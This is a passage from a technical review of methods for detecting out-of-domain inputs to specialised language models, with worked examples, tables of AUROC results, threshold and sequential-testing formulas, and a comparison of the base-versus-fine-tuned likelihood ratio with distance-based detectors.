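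The comparison was also easy for other methods. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results in which a detector that measures distances between a pretrained model's internal representations reached 1.000 on SST-2 and 0.990 on IMDB without any fine-tuning. They do not report a test of how much of the ratio's advantage is due to text length, such as scoring each text by its average per token or cutting all texts to the same length.

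### Short requests about unfamiliar tasks

Length matters less in the experiments with requests to digital assistants. Gangal and colleagues counted an average of about seven words per sentence in both ROSTD and SNIPS. Zhang and colleagues used these two collections and CLINC150. CLINC150 has 150 intents in areas such as banking and customer support, plus a set of requests that match none of them. In SNIPS, they treated requests about the weather and restaurant bookings as out-of-domain. They also reran the earlier detectors on the same data.

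The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the ratio among methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to large models. Shaheen and Mendelson tested it independently in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). They wanted to keep specialised assistants from accepting requests outside their area, and used the ratio as the baseline for a detector based on a model's internal features. They paired the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models with fine-tuned copies of each.

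The table gives the AUROC, again with the false positive rate at 95% detection in brackets.

| Detector | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Llama 7B | 0.960 (17%) | 0.912 (39%) | 0.821 (54%) |
| Ratio, Llama 7B | 0.994 (2%) | 0.993 (3%) | 0.917 (38%) |
| Ratio, Llama 13B | 0.994 (2%) | 0.995 (3%) | 0.915 (39%) |
| Ratio, Gemma 2B | 0.973 (17%) | 0.975 (15%) | 0.866 (56%) |
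| Ratio, Gemma 9B | 0.955 (26%) | 0.980 (9%) | 0.849 (64%) |
| Gangal and colleagues' method | 0.981 (8%) | 0.955 (19%) | 0.883 (46%) |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 0.990 (4%) | 0.963 (15%) | 0.902 (42%) |
| A detector that uses intent labels | 0.998 (1%) | 0.978 (12%) | 0.982 (9%) |

The Llama pairs beat both earlier methods on all three collections, and on SNIPS they also beat the detector trained on intent labels. An AUROC of 0.993 on seven-word sentences is better evidence for the method than a perfect score on newsgroup posts, because the pair had little text to score, and differences in length could not have helped it much.

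The Gemma pairs did less well. Their AUROC on ROSTD was 0.973 or 0.955, compared with 0.994, a difference that would mean many more false alarms for an operator. In the earlier example of a service that receives 10,000 ordinary requests a day, a threshold set to catch 95% of foreign requests would produce about 230 false alarms a day with the smaller Llama pair, about 1,700 with the smaller Gemma pair and about 2,600 with the larger one. The cause is unclear because the two groups of researchers used different base models and may also have fine-tuned them differently. Anyone who adopts the method should measure the false positive rate with their own pair instead of relying on published figures.

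Larger models were not consistently better. The two Llama pairs performed almost equally, and the larger Gemma pair did worse than the smaller one on two of the three collections. GPT-2 may still have been too small in Jin and colleagues' experiment, because the benefit of size could level off before two billion parameters. But these results are no reason to expect further improvement from larger models.

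CLINC150 was the hardest collection for every pair. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the label-based detector did so well because 150 intent labels carry a lot of information, but this doesn't explain why the pairs did worse than on the other two collections. A likely reason is that the domain is so broad. A copy fine-tuned on 150 kinds of request mainly learns how people phrase requests to an assistant. People phrase out-of-domain requests the same way, so fine-tuning raises the probability of those requests too, which narrows the gap between them and in-domain requests.

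The paper leaves some doubt about which model supplied the likelihood baseline. The symbol Zhang and colleagues use for the baseline denotes the base model in their formula for the ratio, but a model of the domain in their background section. If the baseline was the adapted model's likelihood, the ratio's advantage comes entirely from taking the base model into account. If it was the base model's likelihood, some of the advantage comes from fine-tuning, because the baseline had learned nothing about the domain.

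The result on ROSTD suggests that the baseline used the adapted model. Its AUROC of 0.960 is close to the 0.954 of Gangal and colleagues' LSTM, which they had trained on the domain's requests. There is no obvious reason why a general model would assign so much more probability to requests about alarms and the weather than to other short, grammatical sentences. If the baseline did use the adapted model, comparing that model with the base model raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 0.821 to 0.917.

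### News articles on different topics

Shaheen and Mendelson also tested the ratio on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They treated each category in turn as the domain and the other three as out-of-domain. The articles share a journalistic style, so a detector must rely mainly on topic.

The ratio had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82 with the smaller Gemma model and 0.73 to 0.79 with the larger one. At the threshold that caught 95% of foreign articles, it also flagged 67% to 80% of in-domain articles. The same kind of pair had done almost perfectly on newsgroup posts, with an AUROC above 0.99 on the four foreign collections with reported results.

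This pattern is expected from the log-probability difference. A copy fine-tuned on sports reports learns about teams and scores, and also how journalists open a story, name their sources and abbreviate. Business reports share these conventions, so the copy gives them a higher probability than the base model does. The average log-probability difference of a business report is therefore positive, and whether it falls below that of a sports report depends on a few topical words. Sports was the easiest category for both Gemma pairs, perhaps because its vocabulary is the most distinctive.

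Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because the categories overlap and a reader might well make the same ones. Shaheen and Mendelson examined the articles that their detector most confidently misjudged. When business was the domain, these were mostly science and technology articles about company finances, such as a report on Intel's rising profits. When science and technology was the domain, they were often business articles about software releases and telephone networks.

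But overlap cannot fully explain the ratio's low scores, because Shaheen and Mendelson's detector had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98 on the same articles with the smaller Gemma model. The models' internal features evidently contained information about topic that the ratio did not use.

### Spam

Spam detection is a practical test of the method because operators have plenty of ordinary messages to train on but cannot foresee what spammers will send. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the Llama models on the ordinary messages in four collections and tested whether they could detect the spam using the ratio. For the last column of the table, they also fine-tuned the base model on spam and compared the two fine-tuned copies. The figures are AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter model, except in the column for the larger model.

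| Collection | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio, 13B | Ratio with a spam model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.998 |
| Enron e-mails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.941 | 0.998 |
| SMS text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.810 | 1.000 |

The ratio was far better than likelihood on the first two collections and clearly worse on text messages. When set to catch 95% of the spam texts, the ratio also flagged 49% of ordinary ones, compared with 9% for likelihood. On SpamAssassin, the AUROCs were almost equal, but the ratio's false positive rate was 30%, compared with 10% for likelihood.

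Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to their assumption that out-of-domain text is natural language. Text-message spam often contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters, and the SpamAssassin e-mails include technical header lines. A misspelling such as "pr1ze" sharply lowers the likelihood under both models, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio.

This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues offered it after seeing the results. They could have tested it by correcting the misspellings and scoring the messages again. It is also incomplete, because people use many unusual spellings when they text their friends. Fine-tuning on such messages may also make the adapted model assign too high a probability to spam.

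Message length is another possible cause. Advertisers tend to use most of the space in a text message, while many personal texts are only a few words long. If both kinds of message gain 0.3 nats per token from fine-tuning, a 40-token advertisement gains 12 nats in total and a 10-token personal text gains 3, so the total makes the advertisement look more typical of the domain. Plain likelihood is lower for longer messages, so it would flag the advertisement correctly. Using totals helps the ratio with newsgroup posts but could harm it here.

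The last column shows that comparing two models can work on text messages when the second model represents the right kind of out-of-domain text. But this version needs examples of spam, and an operator who has them can simply train a classifier instead. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, reached 0.997 or more on all four collections when trained as a spam classifier. Even naive Bayes, a decades-old method based on word counts, reached at least 0.971.

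Likelihood was close to guessing on Ling-Spam but was the better detector for text messages. An operator without examples of spam cannot tell which case applies, and so will find it hard to know which detector to trust.

### Scoring the question or the answer

When a specialised model answers questions, the detector can use its answer as well as the question. Zhang and colleagues argue that questions are often too short and uninformative to score on their own, but they noticed that a specialised model often gives odd answers to questions outside its field. They tested this with MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated that 30 states out of 50 is 60% and answered that there are 30 plants. When asked who offered Isaac his daughter, it kept repeating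 that the daughter is not Isaac's mother.

Their method has the adapted model write an answer and then calculates the ratio of the base model's probability to the adapted model's for one of the following:

- the question alone
- the answer alone, without the question as context
- the question followed by the answer
- the answer, with the question as context.

On a log scale, the third score is the sum of the first and the fourth.

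Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on MetaMath and on two other specialised models, one for law and one for medicine. The mathematical questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The out-of-domain questions came from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks). The table gives the AUROC for models with 7 billion parameters.

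| Domain | Foreign questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
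| Medicine | SQuAD | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| Medicine | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| Medicine | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

No score is best in all three fields. Scoring the answer given the question usually works best for mathematics, scoring the answer alone for law, and scoring the question alone for medicine. In an early version of the paper, which covered only mathematics, Zhang and colleagues called the answer given the question consistently best. In the published version, which adds law and medicine, they said this of the answer alone. But the answer alone never came first in the twelve comparisons with mathematical models, which include a larger MetaMath and a set of harder problems.

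Scoring the answer alone does have the advantage of never doing much worse than chance. Its AUROC is above 0.5 throughout the paper's main table, and its lowest value in the full results is 0.496. Scoring the answer given the question produces AUROCs from 0.005 for the law model to 1.000 for the larger MetaMath model, both with PIQA as the out-of-domain data.

The shortness of the questions does not fully explain why using the question alone fails for mathematics. If the questions were just uninformative, the AUROC would be near 0.5. It is 0.054, which means the method usually ranks the kind of problem MetaMath was trained on as more out-of-domain than text that actually is.

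One possible cause is that developers often train such models to predict only the answers, with the questions as context, so their predictions of the questions may get worse. If every token of a question loses 0.2 nats, a 60-token word problem loses 12 nats in total and a 10-token trivia question loses only 2, so the word problem looks more foreign. This cannot be the full explanation, because using the question alone worked very well when the foreign questions came from PIQA.

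The answer given the question has a different weakness, which follows from the fact that the adapted model wrote the answer. If the model samples answers from its own probabilities, the average log-probability difference for a given question is:

average of [ln adapted(answer | question) − ln base(answer | question)] = KL(adapted, base)

This KL divergence compares the two models' answers to that one question, and it can't be negative. The adapted model therefore assigns its own answers at least as high a log-probability, on average, as the base model does, whether or not the question belongs to the domain. The score measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to the question.

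For MetaMath, the score is a reasonable sign of the domain. Fine-tuning taught the model to write worked solutions in a fixed format, so its answers to mathematical problems probably changed more than its answers to other questions. The opposite happened with the law model. Its AUROC of 0.005 means that its answers to nearly all the everyday questions gained more from fine-tuning than its answers to legal ones. This may be because the everyday answers were longer, since the score is again a total over all tokens.

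Even the best score would be of little use in some of these cases. When the domain is school mathematics and the out-of-domain text comes from SQuAD, scoring the answer given the question yields an AUROC of 0.688. The threshold that catches 95% of the SQuAD questions also wrongly flags 97% of the mathematics problems. For the law model, scoring the answer alone wrongly flags 37% of legal questions at the same detection rate.

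Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide whether a specialised or a general model should answer a question. An operator would first have to choose one of the four scores, and the only reliable way to choose is to test them on out-of-domain questions. This removes part of the method's appeal, which is that it needs no out-of-domain examples. The choice also affects computation and delay, because only the score based on the question alone can be calculated before the specialised model has written an answer.

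## How do token differences become a decision about one input?

To judge a single input, an operator combines its token differences into one score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the base model, the adapted model and the adapted model's role. The adapted model represents either newly arriving text, as in Chelba and colleagues' method, or the deployed model's own domain, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.
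2. Run both models on the input and record the log-probability that each gives to every token.
3. For each token, subtract the base model's value from the adapted model's. If the adapted model represents the deployed model's own domain, reverse the sign, so that a higher score always means more mismatch. Then combine the token scores into one score for the input.
4. Compare this score with a threshold chosen on held-out text from the deployed model's domain.
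5. Act on inputs that score above the threshold, for example by passing them to a person.

In the first step, a copy fine-tuned on the inputs themselves seems safer than a ready-made adapted model. Developers commonly fine-tune models to predict only responses, according to *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues got inconsistent results when they scored the answer instead of the question.

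### Sum, mean, maximum or sliding window

An operator can combine token scores by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The operator can also use a sliding window, which averages the scores in every run of, say, 20 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

In this invented example, the adapted model was trained on contracts, and every ordinary contract token has a mismatch score of −0.5. One contract contains a passage of 20 tokens from a drug recipe, each scoring 1.5. Another contains one odd token, such as part of a rare surname, that scores 4.5.

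| Text | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Best 20-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract, 1,000 tokens | −500 | −0.50 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Ordinary contract, 100 tokens | −50 | −0.50 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 tokens, including the recipe | −460 | −0.46 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 tokens, including the surname | −495 | −0.50 | 4.5 | −0.25 |

The sum is highest for the short contract because it has fewer tokens. The mean is alike for the two ordinary contracts, but the recipe raises it by only 0.04, which could easily fall within the normal variation between contracts. The surname raises the maximum more than the recipe does. Only the window ranks the contract with the recipe clearly first.

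The window does so well here because it is exactly as long as the foreign passage. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos, 2026) points out that small windows give noisy results and large ones delay detection. In a document, a large window also dilutes a short passage. Longer texts are more likely to produce a high score by chance because they have more windows (981 in a 1,000-token text, compared with 81 in a 100-token one).

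If the whole input comes from one source, the mean token score is usually better than the maximum because every token contributes some evidence. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared sentences that differed only in a few key words. On two tests of grammar, those words explained at most half of the change in perplexity, and the rest came from other tokens. They studied single models, but a detector that kept only the highest token score would discard the same kind of evidence.

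Combining the mean and the maximum may not help much. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, using the entropy of a model's prediction at each token to detect false answers. They used reference data to convert both values to a common scale. Across 80 combinations of model and dataset, the combined score had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for the mean alone. The answers were at most 256 tokens long, so dilution was probably less of a problem than it would be in a long document.

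### Models with different tokenizers

The token-by-token subtraction works only if both models split the text in the same way. If one model treats "hereto" as a single token and the other splits it into "here" and "to", the tokens don't correspond. Different splits also make per-token averages misleading. Suppose both models give a text the same total log-probability, −30, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. The averages are then −3.0 and −2.0, and the perplexities are 20 and 7.4.

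A fine-tuned model normally shares its base model's tokenizer. The tokenizers may differ when an operator pairs a specialised model with an unrelated general one, perhaps because the original base model is not public. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that models with different tokenizers need a common unit for comparison. Bytes, the units in which computers store characters, can serve this purpose because every token-based model has an equivalent that predicts bytes, as *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows.

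*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses bytes to convert one model's predictions into predictions over another model's tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) reports that a straightforward version of this conversion requires between 30,000 and 250,000 probabilities for each token. A detector could avoid most of that computation by comparing the models on bytes, because it needs only the probability of the text it received.

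In *Ask a Local*, Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025) used a less compute-intensive approximation to find false statements in language models' answers. They expected a false statement about Spain, for example, to be less probable under a Spanish model than under models of other languages. Their specialised models had different tokenizers, so they compared words instead of tokens and gave each word the highest perplexity among its tokens. The first token of a word is usually the hardest to predict, so averaging would have given lower perplexities to models that split words into many tokens.

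They also rescaled each model's perplexities on the question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, leaving out up to five tokens at the start. A general language model then set each specialised model's weight.

Creo and colleagues measured the overlap between the method and human annotators as the text marked by both, divided by the text marked by either. The overlap was around 0.3 in most of the 14 languages, ranging from 0.13 in Mandarin to 0.42 in Italian. Marking every word as false would also score about 0.3, and other methods reached about 0.6. The method's scores were still somewhat informative, since their rank correlation with the annotations was between 0.11 and 0.42, compared with 0 for marking every word.

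Rescaling on the question would be a mistake in a mismatch detector. If the question is out of domain, its perplexity may be unusually high under one of the models, and setting every model's average to zero removes that difference. An operator would have to rescale on a fixed set of in-domain texts instead.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the operator wants a false positive rate of 1% and has 1,000 in-domain contracts that were not used in fine-tuning. The operator scores them all and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Because the contracts are only a sample, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With only 100 contracts, the threshold would depend entirely on the highest score.

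Seldon's software can also set a threshold from a mixed batch of normal and foreign inputs if the operator knows roughly what share is normal. For a batch that is 95% normal, it would use the 95th percentile of the scores. If the operator guesses the share wrongly, the threshold will be wrong.

The texts used to set the threshold must not include any fine-tuning examples, because fine-tuning also raises the probability of texts the model has memorised. The evidence comes from research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses the same log-probability difference as the contrastive pair, with the original model as the reference.

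In one experiment, GPT-2-XL was fine-tuned on news articles. The average difference was 0.30 nats per token on 1,000 training texts but only 0.02 on 1,000 unseen texts from the same collection. Most of the gain on the training texts therefore came from having seen those texts, not from learning the domain. If the two models were assigned the roles Zhang and colleagues use, a threshold set on the training texts would wrongly flag many new articles.

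Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. On Llama 2, Ilić and colleagues' detector distinguished training texts from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.999 after full fine-tuning and 0.840 after LoRA. Savine (2025, *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*) fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical texts about drug side effects and found that memorisation increased as LoRA added more weights, but eventually levelled off. Near-copies of training texts probably cause the same problem, so it makes sense to hold back whole groups of related documents, such as all the contracts from one client.

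### How much text is enough?

A longer input gives a more reliable mean, because chance variation between tokens partly cancels out. The number of tokens needed for a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% is approximately:

tokens = [(2.33 + 1.28) × standard deviation ÷ difference in means]²

The difference in means is the gap between the average token scores of foreign text and in-domain text. The threshold has to be 2.33 standard errors above the domain's mean, so that only 1% of in-domain texts exceed it, and 1.28 standard errors below the foreign mean, so that 90% of foreign texts do. (The standard error is the standard deviation of the token scores divided by the square root of the number of tokens.)

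The first column of results below assumes that token scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats in both sources. Both assumptions are for illustration and don't come from measurements. The other columns change one assumption at a time.

| Difference in means | Independent tokens | Correlation of 0.06 | Correlation of 0.3 | Standard deviation of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 13 | 15 | 24 | 52 |
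| 0.2 nats | 81 | 92 | 151 | 325 |
| 0.04 nats | 2,030 | 2,300 | 3,780 | 8,140 |

A short sentence is enough if the sources differ by 0.5 nats per token, but a difference of 0.04 requires several pages. The recipe in the earlier example raised the mean by 0.04, but that contract had only 1,000 tokens. The figure of 13 tokens is probably optimistic, since the formula also assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and a few extreme tokens can dominate the average of such a short text.

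The middle columns allow for correlation between neighbouring tokens, which makes each new token less informative. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives a standard approximation for this:

effective tokens = tokens × (1 − correlation) ÷ (1 + correlation)

Villani and colleagues measured a median correlation of 0.061 between the entropies of neighbouring tokens, but in about 16% of the answers the correlation was above 0.3 or below -0.3. Log-probability differences may be correlated to a different degree.

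Texts from the same domain can also have different long-run averages, and reading more of each text does not remove that variation. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) similarly notes that averages of estimates made within conversations do not describe the differences between conversations. If the long-run averages of individual contracts vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 27 tokens instead of 13, and a difference of 0.04 cannot be detected at these error rates, however long the contract is.

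The right threshold also depends on text length. Under the assumptions of the first column, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 100-token texts would flag 23% of 10-token texts, because a mean over fewer tokens varies more. In Ilić and colleagues' experiment, the unseen texts that their detector mistook for training texts averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all unseen texts. An operator whose inputs vary widely in length should therefore set separate thresholds for short and long texts.

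### From one input to a stream

An operator may also want to know whether the traffic as a whole has changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes between asking whether one answer is good and asking whether a system's behaviour has changed. A threshold for single inputs is poorly suited to the second question because every input is another chance for a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent inputs is 63%.

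The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, adds up log-likelihood ratios until there is enough evidence for a decision. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos give its two thresholds:

upper = ln [(1 − miss rate) ÷ false positive rate]

lower = ln [miss rate ÷ (1 − false positive rate)]

With a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 4.50 and the lower threshold is −2.29. The test reports a mismatch if the running sum reaches the upper threshold, reports a match if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise continues.

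The contract phrase "the parties hereto agree" had differences of 0.22, 2.30, 3.91 and 0.69. If the adapted model represents newly arriving text, the running sum goes from 0.22 to 2.53 to 6.44, and the test reports a mismatch at "hereto". If the adapted model represents the deployed model's own domain, the signs reverse and the test reports a match at "parties". The error rates are correct only if the models' probabilities are correct, and a decision made after two or three words is not very trustworthy.

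Stopping early saves little on a single input, because a Transformer scores all the input's tokens together. The test is more useful when evidence arrives over time, for example when an operator wants to classify a new customer's documents after seeing as few of them as possible. The test assumes that all the text comes from the same source.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is designed for a source that may change at an unknown moment. Suppose ordinary inputs have an average score of −0.5 and foreign inputs 0.8, and the traffic becomes foreign after 1,000 ordinary inputs. A plain running sum would have fallen to about −500 by then, and it would take 625 foreign inputs to bring it back to zero. CUSUM prevents this by resetting negative sums to zero:

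running score = the larger of 0 and (previous running score + new score)

With a threshold of 9.2, CUSUM raises the alarm after about 12 foreign inputs. That threshold is the natural logarithm of 10,000, and it limits false alarms to an average of one per 10,000 inputs or fewer if the scores are true log-likelihood ratios of independent inputs. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the approximate delay when false alarms are rare:

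delay = ln (average number of inputs between false alarms) ÷ KL divergence

The KL divergence here is the average score of a foreign input, 0.8. Allowing only one false alarm per million inputs would lengthen the delay to about 17 inputs, so a stricter limit on false alarms adds little delay. A subtle change would take much longer to detect. If the divergence were 0.04, the delay would be about 230 inputs even at one false alarm per 10,000.

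CUSUM can also run over the tokens of a single document, where it works like a sliding window without a fixed length. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it this way to find where a model starts making things up. A version that assumed bell-shaped distributions took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, and one that learned its scores from data was much faster.

Scores from a contrastive pair often need adjusting before CUSUM can use them. A copy fine-tuned on sports reports may also predict business reports better than the base model does. Both kinds of report can then have negative mismatch scores, which would keep CUSUM near zero for either kind. The operator has to add a constant that makes the average score negative for ordinary inputs and positive for foreign ones, and choosing that constant requires a guess about the foreign inputs. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022)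 warns that CUSUM performs less well when its assumptions about the two sources are wrong.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos offer a version that needs only in-domain data and an estimate of the smallest change worth detecting. It adds up how far the squared deviations from the in-domain average exceed their usual size. They tested it on target tracking, chaotic systems and network security data, but not on text.

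Repeated testing has caused many false alarms in practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored language models that grade other systems' output. A common test based on recent averages raised false alarms on 67% and 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A calibrated relative of CUSUM controlled false alarms but missed a subtle change. A test designed to stay valid no matter how often someone checks it did better at both avoiding false alarms and detecting changes.

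Thresholds may not transfer between models. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 changes in long dialogues with Llama 3 and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3.

### Cost and possible actions

The detector needs one forward pass through each model, in which the model processes the input once without generating anything. If the adapted model is also the deployed model, it has to process the input anyway, so only the base model's pass is extra. If the adapted model was made with LoRA, keeping both models also takes little extra memory, because they share most of their weights.

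The operator also needs the log-probability of every input token under both models. Lu and colleagues name Gemini and Grok as commercial services that provide token log-probabilities, and operators who run open models can obtain them directly. A service that provides them only for generated text is not enough.

When an input exceeds the threshold, the system can decline to answer, route the input to another model or ask a person to check it. The right threshold depends on which of these it does. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with 10,000 ordinary inputs a day would send its reviewers 100 false alarms a day. Sending the same 100 inputs to a general model would do little harm if that model handles ordinary requests almost as well. An operator could therefore use a low threshold for rerouting and a higher one for human review.

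An alarm about a stream does not identify which inputs are foreign, so it calls for different measures. Xie suggests recalibrating or auditing the system, switching to a fallback, bringing in human reviewers or suspending a feature. With a contrastive pair, the operator could also fine-tune a new copy of the base model on recent traffic and measure its gain on held-out inputs, as Chelba and colleagues did.

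## How does the pair compare with distances between internal representations?

Distances between internal representations detect text from a clearly different source about as well as a contrastive pair does, with a much smaller model. They can also detect new topics within a familiar kind of text better than the pair, though often only with a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The pair uses the probabilities that models give to tokens, while the distances use the numbers that a model computes on the way to its output.

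### From a text to a distance

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates that vector in each layer. A detector gets a single vector for a whole text, called the text's representation, by taking the vector of a special token at the start or averaging the vectors of all tokens. Similar texts tend to have similar representations, so the detector measures how far a text's representation is from those of the domain's training texts.

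Straight-line distance is a poor measure, because representations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

distance(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the input's representation, μ is the average representation of the domain's texts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. (This is the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order.)

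Suppose a representation had two numbers, which vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 3 and 1. An input at (6, 0) is further from the centre in a straight line than one at (0, 4). But the first is two standard deviations out and the second is four, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4 and 16. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, found that Mahalanobis distance was better than straight-line distance by a wide margin at detecting out-of-domain requests to dialogue systems.

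According to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), the distance often fails when foreign inputs resemble the domain. The paper's remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

relative distance = distance to the domain − distance to the background

Suppose an oddly formatted contract lies 30 from the domain and 28 from the background, while a recipe lies 20 from the domain and 5 from the background. The contract is more foreign by plain distance, but subtracting the background distance leaves 2 for the contract and 15 for the recipe, so the recipe is more foreign by relative distance. The subtraction removes what makes the contract unusual relative to both the domain and the background, much as the pair's subtraction removes the difficulty of predicting telephone numbers.

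The resemblance to the pair is also mathematical. If the representations form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, the logarithm of their probability density at z is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis distance. Therefore:

relative distance = 2 × [ln background(z) − ln domain(z)] + constant

A threshold on the relative distance is thus a threshold on a likelihood ratio between two clouds of representations.

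*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the original version, in which the domain distance is the distance to the nearest class of training examples, and the background is a single cloud fitted to all the training data regardless of class. If the domain has only one class, the two clouds are identical and the relative distance is always zero. Developers without class labels therefore need a separate background collection.

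Nearest-neighbour detection does not assume that representations are normally distributed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every representation to length 1 and score an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training example. The operator has to choose k and store the training representations, but approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored items.

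### Why class labels help

Suppose a digital assistant handles two kinds of request. On a single scale, the representations of one kind centre on 0 and those of the other on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A foreign request lies at 5. A single distribution fitted to all the training requests is also centred at 5, so the foreign request looks typical. With class labels, the detector can fit one distribution per class and find that the request is five standard deviations from both centres.

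Developers can also use labels to fine-tune the model as a classifier, which moves the representations of different classes further apart. Podolskiy and colleagues did this, and their method was the label-based detector that clearly beat the pairs on CLINC150 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

The fine-tuning probably matters more than fitting a separate cloud to each class. Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between variants of the Mahalanobis distance, including a "marginal" one that fits a single cloud to all classes. Labels may also help little if the model has not learned to separate the classes.

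### Distances without fine-tuning

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested distances in RoBERTa, a language model with about 110 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning. Each text's representation came from the model's second-to-last layer. Each fine-tuned version was trained to predict class labels in ten passes through the domain's training data. The table shows the AUROC for the standard form of this training.

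| Domain | Foreign text | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Neighbours, pretrained | Neighbours, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| Some NewsCategory topics | Other NewsCategory topics | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

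On newsgroup posts, the pretrained model did about as well as Zhang and colleagues' pairs, which used models over 60 times larger. With a threshold that accepted 95% of newsgroup posts, the pretrained model detected all the RTE texts, while the best fine-tuned version missed about a quarter.

As with the pair, text length may explain some of this success, because a representation can reflect length. IMDB reviews are again the fairer comparison with newsgroup posts, and the distances still separated those two almost perfectly.

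In the last row, both sets of articles come from the same news collection and differ only in topic. The pretrained model's Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing, even though it used a separate centre for each class. Fine-tuning helped in this row, although it hurt in every other row.

The angles between representations explain both effects. Uppaal and colleagues measured the angles between the centres of the classes, and between each text and the centre of its own class. In the pretrained model, the centres of the news topics were only 3 degrees apart on average, while texts lay about 9 degrees from their own centre, so the topics overlapped almost completely. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres were 89 degrees apart and texts lay about 34 degrees from their own centre, so an article on a new topic could stand out more.

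The same change makes distant text harder to detect. The pretrained model places all newsgroup posts in one compact cluster, away from other collections. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into separate classes, and foreign texts can end up in the gaps between them. The effect grows with training. In one version, the AUROC for RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. If there is enough memory, an operator could instead keep the original model for detection and use the fine-tuned one for the task.

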